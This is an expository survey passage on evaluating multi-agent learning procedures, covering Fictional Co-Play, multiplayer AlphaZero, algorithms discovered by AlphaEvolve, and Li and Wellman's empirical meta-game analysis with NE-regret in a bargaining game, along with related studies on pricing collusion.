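FCP is a simpler way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes first training 32 partners separately through self-play and keeping three checkpoints of each: one from before training, one from the end, and the one whose score is closest to half the final score. FCP then trains a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 frozen policies. The agent encounters different conventions because the partners come from different runs, and it learns from the early checkpoints to work with partners who make mistakes.

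FCP was tested in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together. According to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), FCP agents trained without human data performed well with unfamiliar AI partners and with humans. The number of training partners can vary, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) used three checkpoints from each of eight runs.

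Different seeds do not guarantee different conventions, however. If all 32 runs in the corridor learned to keep left, the FCP agent would never train with a partner that kept right. CoMeDi, another method that *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes, trains partners to score badly with one another so that their conventions differ. An agent could achieve those low scores by recognising strangers and deliberately failing with them, so CoMeDi also trains the agents in mixed situations that discourage this.

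### Three or more players

With more than two players, policies from different equilibria can do badly together, even when the scores always add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose red or blue. If all choose the same colour, everyone scores 0. Otherwise, the player with the odd colour loses 2 and the others gain 1 each. "Everyone chooses red" is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose 2. So is "everyone chooses blue". But if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other two follow the second, the player who chose red loses 2 instead of scoring 0.

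Choosing red is safe only if at least one other player also chooses red. So compared with a two-player zero-sum game, a good result in self-play is weaker evidence that the same policy will do well among unfamiliar players.

AlphaZero's loop can still run with three players. Petosa and Balch (2019), in *Multiplayer AlphaZero*, replaced the single value v with a list containing one value per player. The search passes this list back through the tree, and each player uses its own entry to choose moves, so no value changes sign. The value part of the loss becomes the average squared error over the players.

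"Multiplayer AlphaZero" describes training a multiplayer version of AlphaZero for about 18 hours on each of two games, using one desktop computer. Tic-Tac-Mo is tic-tac-toe for three players on a 3 × 5 board. Connect 3x3 is a version of Connect Four in which three players each try to get three in a row. In Tic-Tac-Mo, one AlphaZero agent using 50 simulations per move was competitive with two ordinary tree-search players using up to about 3,000 simulations per move.

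Four graduate students then played six rounds of each game against two AlphaZero agents with 500 simulations per move.

| | AlphaZero wins | Ties | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Mo | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Connect 3x3 | 19 | 0 | 5 |

If all three players were equally good, the two AlphaZero agents would together win two thirds of the decided games on average. The chance of their winning all 14 decided games in Tic-Tac-Mo, as AlphaZero did, would be about 0.3%, so this result is evidence of strength. In Connect 3x3, they would win 16 of 24 games on average, and AlphaZero's 19 wins are within the normal range of chance. The two agents also came from the same training, so the students faced opponents that were adapted to each other's play. The matches against tree-search players are a better test of how one agent performs against opponents it did not train with.

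### Algorithms found by language models

Language models can now design new versions of these procedures. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026, first released in February) applies AlphaEvolve to PSRO and to *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a standard method for solving small games with hidden information. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps versions that score well.

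At each decision, CFR keeps a running total of how much better each move would have done than the current policy. It then plays the moves with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If the totals are 3, 1 and −2, the next probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0. The average policy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

AlphaEvolve developed its algorithms on four small games, and Li and colleagues tested them on those and 14 others, including versions of poker, Liar's Dice and Battleship. They compared the new CFR algorithm, VAD-CFR, with seven existing ones. It had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three in all of them. They compared the new PSRO algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, with five existing ways of computing the mixture in step 3, and it also ranked in the top three in every game.

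Part of VAD-CFR's design helped mainly in the four training games. Li and colleagues reduced the design to three main ideas: leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average, forgetting negative totals quickly, and anticipating the next change. This simplification raised exploitability about sixfold in a typical training game but lowered it by about 24% in a typical test game. All tests ran for 1,000 rounds, so the first idea leaves out half of the run and would need adjusting for shorter runs.

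These results concern exact calculations in small games, with no neural networks or sampling, and they come from a single run of AlphaEvolve. Even with a better mixture in step 3, PSRO would still have to train a new policy in every round, which is its largest use of computation.

In September, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) described, in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, a system that developed general search rules separately from advice about particular games, so that good advice would not make a search rule look better than it was. They compared the results of five runs with 15 tuned versions of Monte Carlo tree search, including PUCT, AlphaZero's selection rule. Every player had 50 milliseconds per move.

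| Type of game | Number of games | Games in which the new rule ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Used during development | 50 | 65.2% |
| Other existing games | 19 | 62.2% |
| Generated by a program | 360 | 70.4% |
| With networks trained by PPO | 17 | 52.9% |

The last row comes closest to AlphaZero because a trained network supplies the move probabilities and values. The new rules had no clear advantage over PUCT there. They also could not make up for missing knowledge of a game. Specialised programs at medium or full strength won nearly every game against them. Against the weakest settings of those programs, the new rules scored at most 10% in 9 × 9 Go and 7% in chess, but 32% to 41% in Othello.

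The same experiments show that beliefs about hidden information can make a player easier to exploit. In Leduc poker, the new search rule alone was less exploitable with 100 simulations than PUCT with 1,000. But when Li and colleagues added a method that uses the opponent's earlier actions to guess their card, the full system's exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21. Such guesses can help against an ordinary opponent, but an ideal opponent can bet in ways that make them wrong.

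## Comparing training procedures in a game of their own

Self-play results do not show how one training procedure compares with another. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) gives an example with PPO agents in a competitive game. One version's win rate in self-play stayed near 50%, while its win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell to 21.6%. Training against a mix of opponents raised the win rate against the random opponent well above 50%, but across ten seeds the two win rates were only moderately correlated (0.47).

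Matches between procedures avoid this problem, but the result of a match between single runs depends on luck with the random seeds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that, on a benchmark of Atari games, comparing only the average scores from five runs per game makes a change with no real effect look like an improvement about half the time.

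Li and Wellman's meta-game, in which each player chooses a training procedure, deals with both problems because its payoffs are averages over many combinations of seeds. They estimate these payoffs by simulation, an approach called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. According to *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025), researchers developed this approach to study situations too complex to specify and solve by formal analysis.

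### Earlier games between algorithms

*Selecting Strategies Using Empirical Game Models* (Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2008) sets up a meta-game for algorithms that choose a move from a payoff table. The true table is a small game with payoffs between 0 and 1, but each player sees only a noisy copy. One algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of its noisy copy and plays that. Another assumes the opponent moves at random and plays the best reply.

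Without noise in the players' information, two players who both used the equilibrium algorithm got about 0.83 each, and one who switched to the other algorithm got about 0.67. Once the noise had a standard deviation above roughly 0.2, the other algorithm did better whichever algorithm the opponent used.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a meta-game for players who share a goal. Each player picks a learning algorithm, trains a whole team with it and keeps one member. These members then have to work together. The players can't agree in advance on names for the moves, because the meta-game shuffles the names separately for each player.

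In one example, two partners each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, but partners from separate runs choose the same one only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. An algorithm called *other-play* trains each policy to cope with shuffled lever names, which makes the nine equivalent levers useless for coordination. The policy therefore picks the tenth lever and scores 0.9 with a partner from any other-play run.

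Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play can fail too. Suppose two partners each choose between two equivalent levers in each of two rounds, scoring 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their move or both switch. Partners who share either convention average a total of 0.5, but a partner who repeats and one who switches average −0.5. A fixed rule for choosing between conventions solves the problem, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that this rule is also an arbitrary convention that the players have to share.

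### From training runs to a payoff table

Li and Wellman extended the idea to different training procedures and to games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Their method has six steps:

1. Train each procedure with several seeds and keep all the resulting policy profiles.
2. Play every profile against every other and record the average payoffs. Each profile plays every seat equally often, so a procedure for chess would have to produce both a good White policy and a good Black one.
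3. For each procedure, draw a new set of seeds at random from those it trained with. The same seed can come up more than once.
4. Build a payoff table with one row and one column per procedure. Each entry is the average payoff over the seeds drawn for the two procedures.
5. Calculate statistics from the table, such as each procedure's average payoff.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, and report the average and the spread of each statistic.

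Drawing new sets from existing data is called *bootstrapping*. With ten seeds, a new set contains six or seven different seeds on average. If a statistic changes a lot from set to set, it depends heavily on which runs were in the comparison. The repetitions reuse the payoffs recorded in step 2, so they need no further training or play.

Bootstrapping cannot capture behaviour that never appeared in the original runs. If a negotiating convention emerges in one run in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten runs contain no example of it, in which case the reported spread will not reflect it.

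Omidshafiei and colleagues also use the term "meta-game" for the table of results between AlphaGo versions that they rank with α-Rank. Each row of that table represents one trained agent, whereas a row in Li and Wellman's table represents all the players that a procedure may produce, as if someone chose the procedure and then picked one of its runs at random.

### Uniform score and NE-regret

Let u(m, k) be the average payoff of a player who uses procedure m against one who uses procedure k. The *uniform score* of m is its average payoff when all M procedures are equally likely opponents:

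uniform score of m = [u(m, 1) + … + u(m, M)] / M

*NE-regret* compares m with a Nash equilibrium of the table instead. Let σ be an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture of procedures. Then

NE-regret of m = u(σ, σ) − u(m, σ)

This is the amount a player would lose by choosing m while the opponent sticks to the equilibrium.

The two statistics can rank procedures differently. Suppose A beats B by 0.1 and W by 0.2, while B beats W by 0.9.

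| | Against A | Against B | Against W | Uniform score | NE-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **B** | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| **W** | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.37 | 0.2 |

B has the highest uniform score because it beats W heavily. But A beats both B and W, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose A. Against A, a player with B loses 0.1 and a player with W loses 0.2.

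B earns more than A if over one eighth of the opponents use W, and less if fewer do. Li and Wellman prefer NE-regret because people who choose sensibly will rarely pick a procedure with obvious flaws, so success against it should count for little. They add that anyone with good reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents.

A table can have several equilibria. Like Nash averaging, Li and Wellman's method uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly. Finding it is hard in general but practical for a few dozen procedures. The calculation marks each procedure as on or off. A procedure that is on must earn exactly the equilibrium payoff, while one that is off has zero probability and can earn at most that payoff. An optimisation program then searches for the settings and probabilities that give the highest entropy.

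### A bargaining experiment with 17 procedures

Li and Wellman tested the method on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 to either player. For example, the pool might hold one book, two hats and three balls, which the first player values at 4, 3 and 0 each and the second at 1, 0 and 3. The first player can then take the book and the hats, worth 10 to them, and leave the balls, which are worth 9 to the second. But neither knows the other's values, so they have to find such a deal through offers and counter-offers. If they don't agree, both get 0.

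The experiment used two versions of the game:

- **Free delay.** The players have up to ten rounds, and waiting costs nothing. Near the end, a player can demand almost everything, because the other's only alternative is to get nothing.
- **Costly delay.** The players have up to 30 rounds, but the talks break down with a probability of 12.5% in each round, and the value of a deal falls by 6.5% per round. Waiting one more round therefore costs about 18% of a deal's expected value.

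Eight of the 17 entries were learning methods: IDPPO, MAPPO, R-NaD, NFSP, PSRO, FCP, Gumbel search and an AlphaZero-style search. Six more were variants that added search, removed it or used only the last policy from PSRO. The other three followed fixed rules. "Tough" never accepts an offer and always asks for as much as possible, "Soft" accepts every offer, and the third chooses legal actions at random.

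Before each simulation, both searches sample the opponent's hidden values based on the offers so far, like the search that Timbers and colleagues used against frozen players. But both have to assume that the opponent follows the program's own policy network. The AlphaZero-style search otherwise chooses moves as AlphaZero does. All the search players ran 200 simulations per decision.

Ten seeds per entry gave 170 policy profiles. Li and Wellman played 20,000 games for each of the 28,900 pairings of a first and a second player, 578 million in total, and built a million payoff tables from the results. The table gives the averages for the main entries.

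| Procedure | NE-regret, free delay | NE-regret, costly delay | Uniform score, free delay | Uniform score, costly delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel search with R-NaD networks | 0.002 | 0.000 | 6.16 | 6.15 |
| Gumbel search in training and play | 0.010 | 0.005 | 6.22 | 6.08 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.045 | 5.98 | 6.12 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.092 | 0.075 | 6.07 | 6.06 |
| PSRO | 0.417 | 0.488 | 5.90 | 5.69 |
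| Gumbel search with IDPPO networks | 0.480 | 0.450 | 6.09 | 5.82 |
| NFSP | 0.806 | 0.421 | 5.77 | 5.79 |
| FCP | 1.116 | 0.360 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.542 | 4.02 | 2.69 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 1.918 | 3.77 | 4.35 |
| Random | 4.274 | 4.161 | 2.39 | 2.37 |

The same four procedures had the lowest NE-regret in both versions, in the same order. The AlphaZero-style search came fourth, but its regret was under 1% of the pool's value. The top two procedures cannot be reliably ranked against each other because their 95% intervals overlap in both versions.

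Rankings by NE-regret and uniform score differed most for Gumbel search with IDPPO networks in the version with free delay, where it was third by uniform score but eighth by NE-regret. R-NaD was sixth by uniform score and third by NE-regret. As in the example with A, B and W, a procedure can get a high uniform score by doing very well against weak opponents.

FCP ranked fourteenth with free delay and sixth with costly delay. Its players tend to accept deals readily, which helps when delay is costly. Li and Wellman also multiplied each procedure's payoff against the equilibrium by its opponent's payoff. This product, based on the *Nash bargaining solution* from economics, is high when both sides do well. With costly delay, FCP had the third-highest product, 43.3, while Tough had 2.3.

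Li and Wellman separately tested the learning methods by training a PPO agent as an approximate best response. Most of the methods reliably came close to an equilibrium, but they differed widely in the meta-game. Equilibria are not interchangeable in a bargaining game, so measuring only distance from equilibrium would not have shown much of the difference between the procedures.

### What search contributed

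Five sets of networks played both with and without search, which gives ten comparisons over the two versions. The table shows NE-regret. The AlphaZero-style networks used their own kind of search, and the others used Gumbel search.

| Networks trained by | Free delay, no search | Free delay, search | Costly delay, no search | Costly delay, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
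| Gumbel search | 0.575 | 0.010 | 0.294 | 0.005 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.843 | 0.092 | 0.412 | 0.075 |
| MAPPO | 0.721 | 0.354 | 1.135 | 0.729 |
| IDPPO | 0.766 | 0.480 | 0.749 | 0.450 |

Search reduced regret in all ten comparisons. The AlphaZero-style raw network ranked thirteenth with free delay, so the search player's fourth place depends heavily on search during play.

The training method also mattered. R-NaD without search had lower average regret than the AlphaZero-style player with 200 simulations, although their intervals overlap when delay is free. Li and Wellman suggest that training with search produces networks that are particularly suited to the same search in play. The PPO results support this, because even with search added, the PPO networks did much worse than the players that had also trained with it. But R-NaD's networks, which had trained without search, did at least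 as well with Gumbel search as the networks trained for it.

### Best-response graphs

A *best-response graph* has a point for each procedure and an arrow from m to k if k gets the highest payoff against m. In the example with A, B and W, the arrow from W leads to B, because B beats W by 0.9 and A beats it by only 0.2. The arrow from B leads to A, and the arrow from A leads back to A. Li and Wellman drew the graph for every resampled table and recorded how often each arrow occurred.

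Many arrows led to Gumbel search with R-NaD networks in both versions. Tough was the best response to Soft, as expected. The best response to a raw network was sometimes the search player that used the same network. Li and Wellman think this happens because the search is good at predicting and responding to its own network, while the search player and the raw network behave similarly against other opponents.

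An arrow from a procedure to itself means that no player in the pool does better against it than another player of the same kind. IDPPO and MAPPO often had such arrows, which fits earlier findings that self-play agents adapt too closely to themselves. But Gumbel search with R-NaD networks also had one in most tables, even though it did best overall. NFSP and FCP had no strong arrows to themselves, perhaps because both train against an even mixture of opponents.

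Part of this tendency may come from how the table handles seeds. A procedure's payoff against itself includes games between two policies from the same training run, which are already adapted to each other. When ten seeds are resampled, these games typically make up 19% of the average. In the lever game, they would raise the self-play algorithm's payoff against itself from 0.11 to 0.28. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) apply a similar method to pricing programs, but draw a new policy whenever the two sides would otherwise use the same policy or partners from the same run.

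### Dependence on the pool

All of these statistics depend on which procedures take part. Removing W from the example lowers B's uniform score from 0.27 to −0.05, below A's 0.05. NE-regret is less sensitive to weak procedures, but adding a strong one can change it completely.

The attack on KataGo shows how much adding one player to the pool can change the equilibrium. In a pool of KataGo and an amateur, all the equilibrium weight is on KataGo. If the adversary that beats KataGo joins, and the amateur always beats the adversary, KataGo's weight falls to about a third, even though KataGo has not changed. A low NE-regret therefore means only that a procedure performs well against the others in the pool.

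Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested this kind of limited comparison in small poker games, where they could also compute exact best responses. They measured the regret of several versions of PSRO, first against the pooled policies that all the versions had found and then against those best responses. The first measure gives only a lower bound on regret, and it also ranked the versions incorrectly. Fictitious play had lower regret than the other versions against the pooled policies but higher regret in the full game.

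Real results also change with the pool. Luo and colleagues compared several versions of *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run value of each price a seller can set. One version had an NE-regret of zero in a pool of ten entries that all started with optimistic expectations about cooperation. In another pool of 12, which included more cautious versions, it had the highest uniform score but ranked ninth by NE-regret.

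Li and Wellman tried to reduce this problem by including many kinds of current methods. A wider pool makes a good result more convincing, but none of the 17 entries was trained specifically to exploit the winner.

### When the table has several equilibria

If a procedure is its own best response, both players using it is an equilibrium. A table with two such procedures therefore has at least two equilibria, and NE-regret depends on which one the calculation uses.

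The lever game can serve as a small meta-game. The table shows the average payoff to each partner, counting only policies from separate runs.

| | Self-play | Other-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Other-play** | 0 | 0.90 |

Both partners using self-play is an equilibrium, and so is both using other-play. In a third equilibrium, each partner uses self-play with a probability of 89% and other-play with a probability of 11%. This equilibrium has the highest entropy, so Li and Wellman's rule would select it. Against this mixture, both algorithms earn about 0.10, and both have an NE-regret of zero. Yet two partners who choose other-play earn eight times as much as two who choose self-play. The uniform score, which was the less useful statistic in the example with A, B and W, ranks the algorithms more sensibly here, giving other-play 0.45 and self-play 0.06.

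Li and Wellman acknowledge that NE-regret depends on the choice of equilibrium, which they say is unavoidable in games with more than one. They choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy because it rewards procedures that can handle a wide range of rational opponents. The lever game shows that this choice can give a lot of weight to a poor procedure. Also reporting each procedure's payoff against itself would reveal the difference.

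Using one rule for all procedures does prevent another kind of error. Wang and colleagues describe a small game in which two versions of PSRO had found the same two moves. When each version combined them by its own rule, one had a regret of 2 per player and the other 1.5, so the second wrongly appeared to have found better moves. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating every method with the same rule, as Li and Wellman do.

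Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, propose a statistic that avoids choosing among Nash equilibria. It uses *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator may coordinate the players' choices. The mediator draws a combination of procedures at random, and no player can gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always using the same procedure. For a joint distribution μ over combinations, the rating of procedure m is

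rating of m = average over μ of [payoff from always using m − payoff from following the mediator]

The rating is never positive, because μ is an equilibrium. To choose μ, the method makes the largest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that have reached this limit, and repeats the calculation for the others. The result is unique, and standard optimisation software can find it on an ordinary computer.

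Adding copies of an entry does not change deviation ratings. Earlier methods could guarantee this only in two-player zero-sum games. Marris and colleagues show the difference in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. By changing how many players in the pool favoured each move, they could make any of the three moves rank first by uniform score, while the deviation ratings stayed equal.

They also simulated a simple form of development. They started with eight random policies per player, then repeatedly removed the lowest-rated quarter and added new random ones. Both uniform scores and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum.

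Deviation ratings do not help with the lever table, however. Both algorithms get a rating of −0.10, because the method chooses a distribution in which the partners both use self-play 89% of the time. A statistic based on the players' incentives to switch can fail to show that one convention is much better for everyone.

### Fixed settings and unequal computation

Li and Wellman trained every procedure with one fixed set of hyperparameters, after tuning the learning rates to bring the policies close to equilibrium. A different learning rate or network might change a procedure's rank, and the bootstrap intervals cover only variation across seeds. Li and Wellman reply that differently tuned versions can enter the meta-game as separate procedures. The meta-game can then show which settings are good choices against the others, although each added version needs its own training runs.

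The procedures also used very different amounts of computation. Li and Wellman aimed for roughly equal numbers of training games and list one million games for each of the self-play methods. But a method that searches with 200 simulations per decision uses far more computation per game than PPO. PSRO trained new policies in 32 rounds, with a million games for each policy, and FCP first needed 32 complete self-play runs. R-NaD did better than PSRO with no more than a thirty-second of its training games, while the search methods did better than PPO but used much more computation. With a fixed computing budget, the ranking might be different.

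The experiment is weak evidence about which procedure would learn Go best. Its AlphaZero-style player had to guess hidden values, used a small network with two layers of 256 units, and played a game in which both sides can gain. R-NaD's damping is useful when a player has to randomize its moves, which Go does not require. Ranking learners at Go would require repeating the comparison in Go, with several full training runs for each learner.

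### Pricing programs and random games

Luo and colleagues used a meta-game to ask whether pricing programs would learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the sellers. Earlier experiments had found such collusion between two programs with identical settings. Luo and colleagues instead made the settings part of the strategy by letting each seller choose a starting policy and a learning rate. In the main experiment, Q-learning programs set prices for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

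When both sellers had the same costs, they still colluded. In one equilibrium, both chose a starting policy that had learned to collude and a high learning rate, and their profits rose about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, profits rose about 50% of the way. When one seller had lower costs, that seller did better by competing, and collusion largely disappeared. An earlier study in which both sellers used the same settings had reported about 76%, even with a larger difference in costs. Assuming that both sellers would use the same settings may have made collusion look more likely than it is.

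Luo and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-5 mini, with six combinations of instructions and price histories. Two of the combinations were equilibria when both sellers used them, and each led to almost complete collusion. These tests allowed only four prices and lasted 50 rounds, so they are weaker evidence about real markets than the Q-learning experiments.

These meta-games measure how results vary between training runs, but researchers can also measure how results vary between games. To test the versions of PSRO that AlphaEvolve designed, Li and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff tables for each combination of players and moves. They reported the average exploitability after dropping the best and worst quarters of the results, and resampled the games 50,000 times to calculate the uncertainty. Testing many games gives better evidence about games in general than testing two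 versions of one bargaining game. But this method works only where exploitability is easy to compute, and it does not show how the resulting policies would do against each other.
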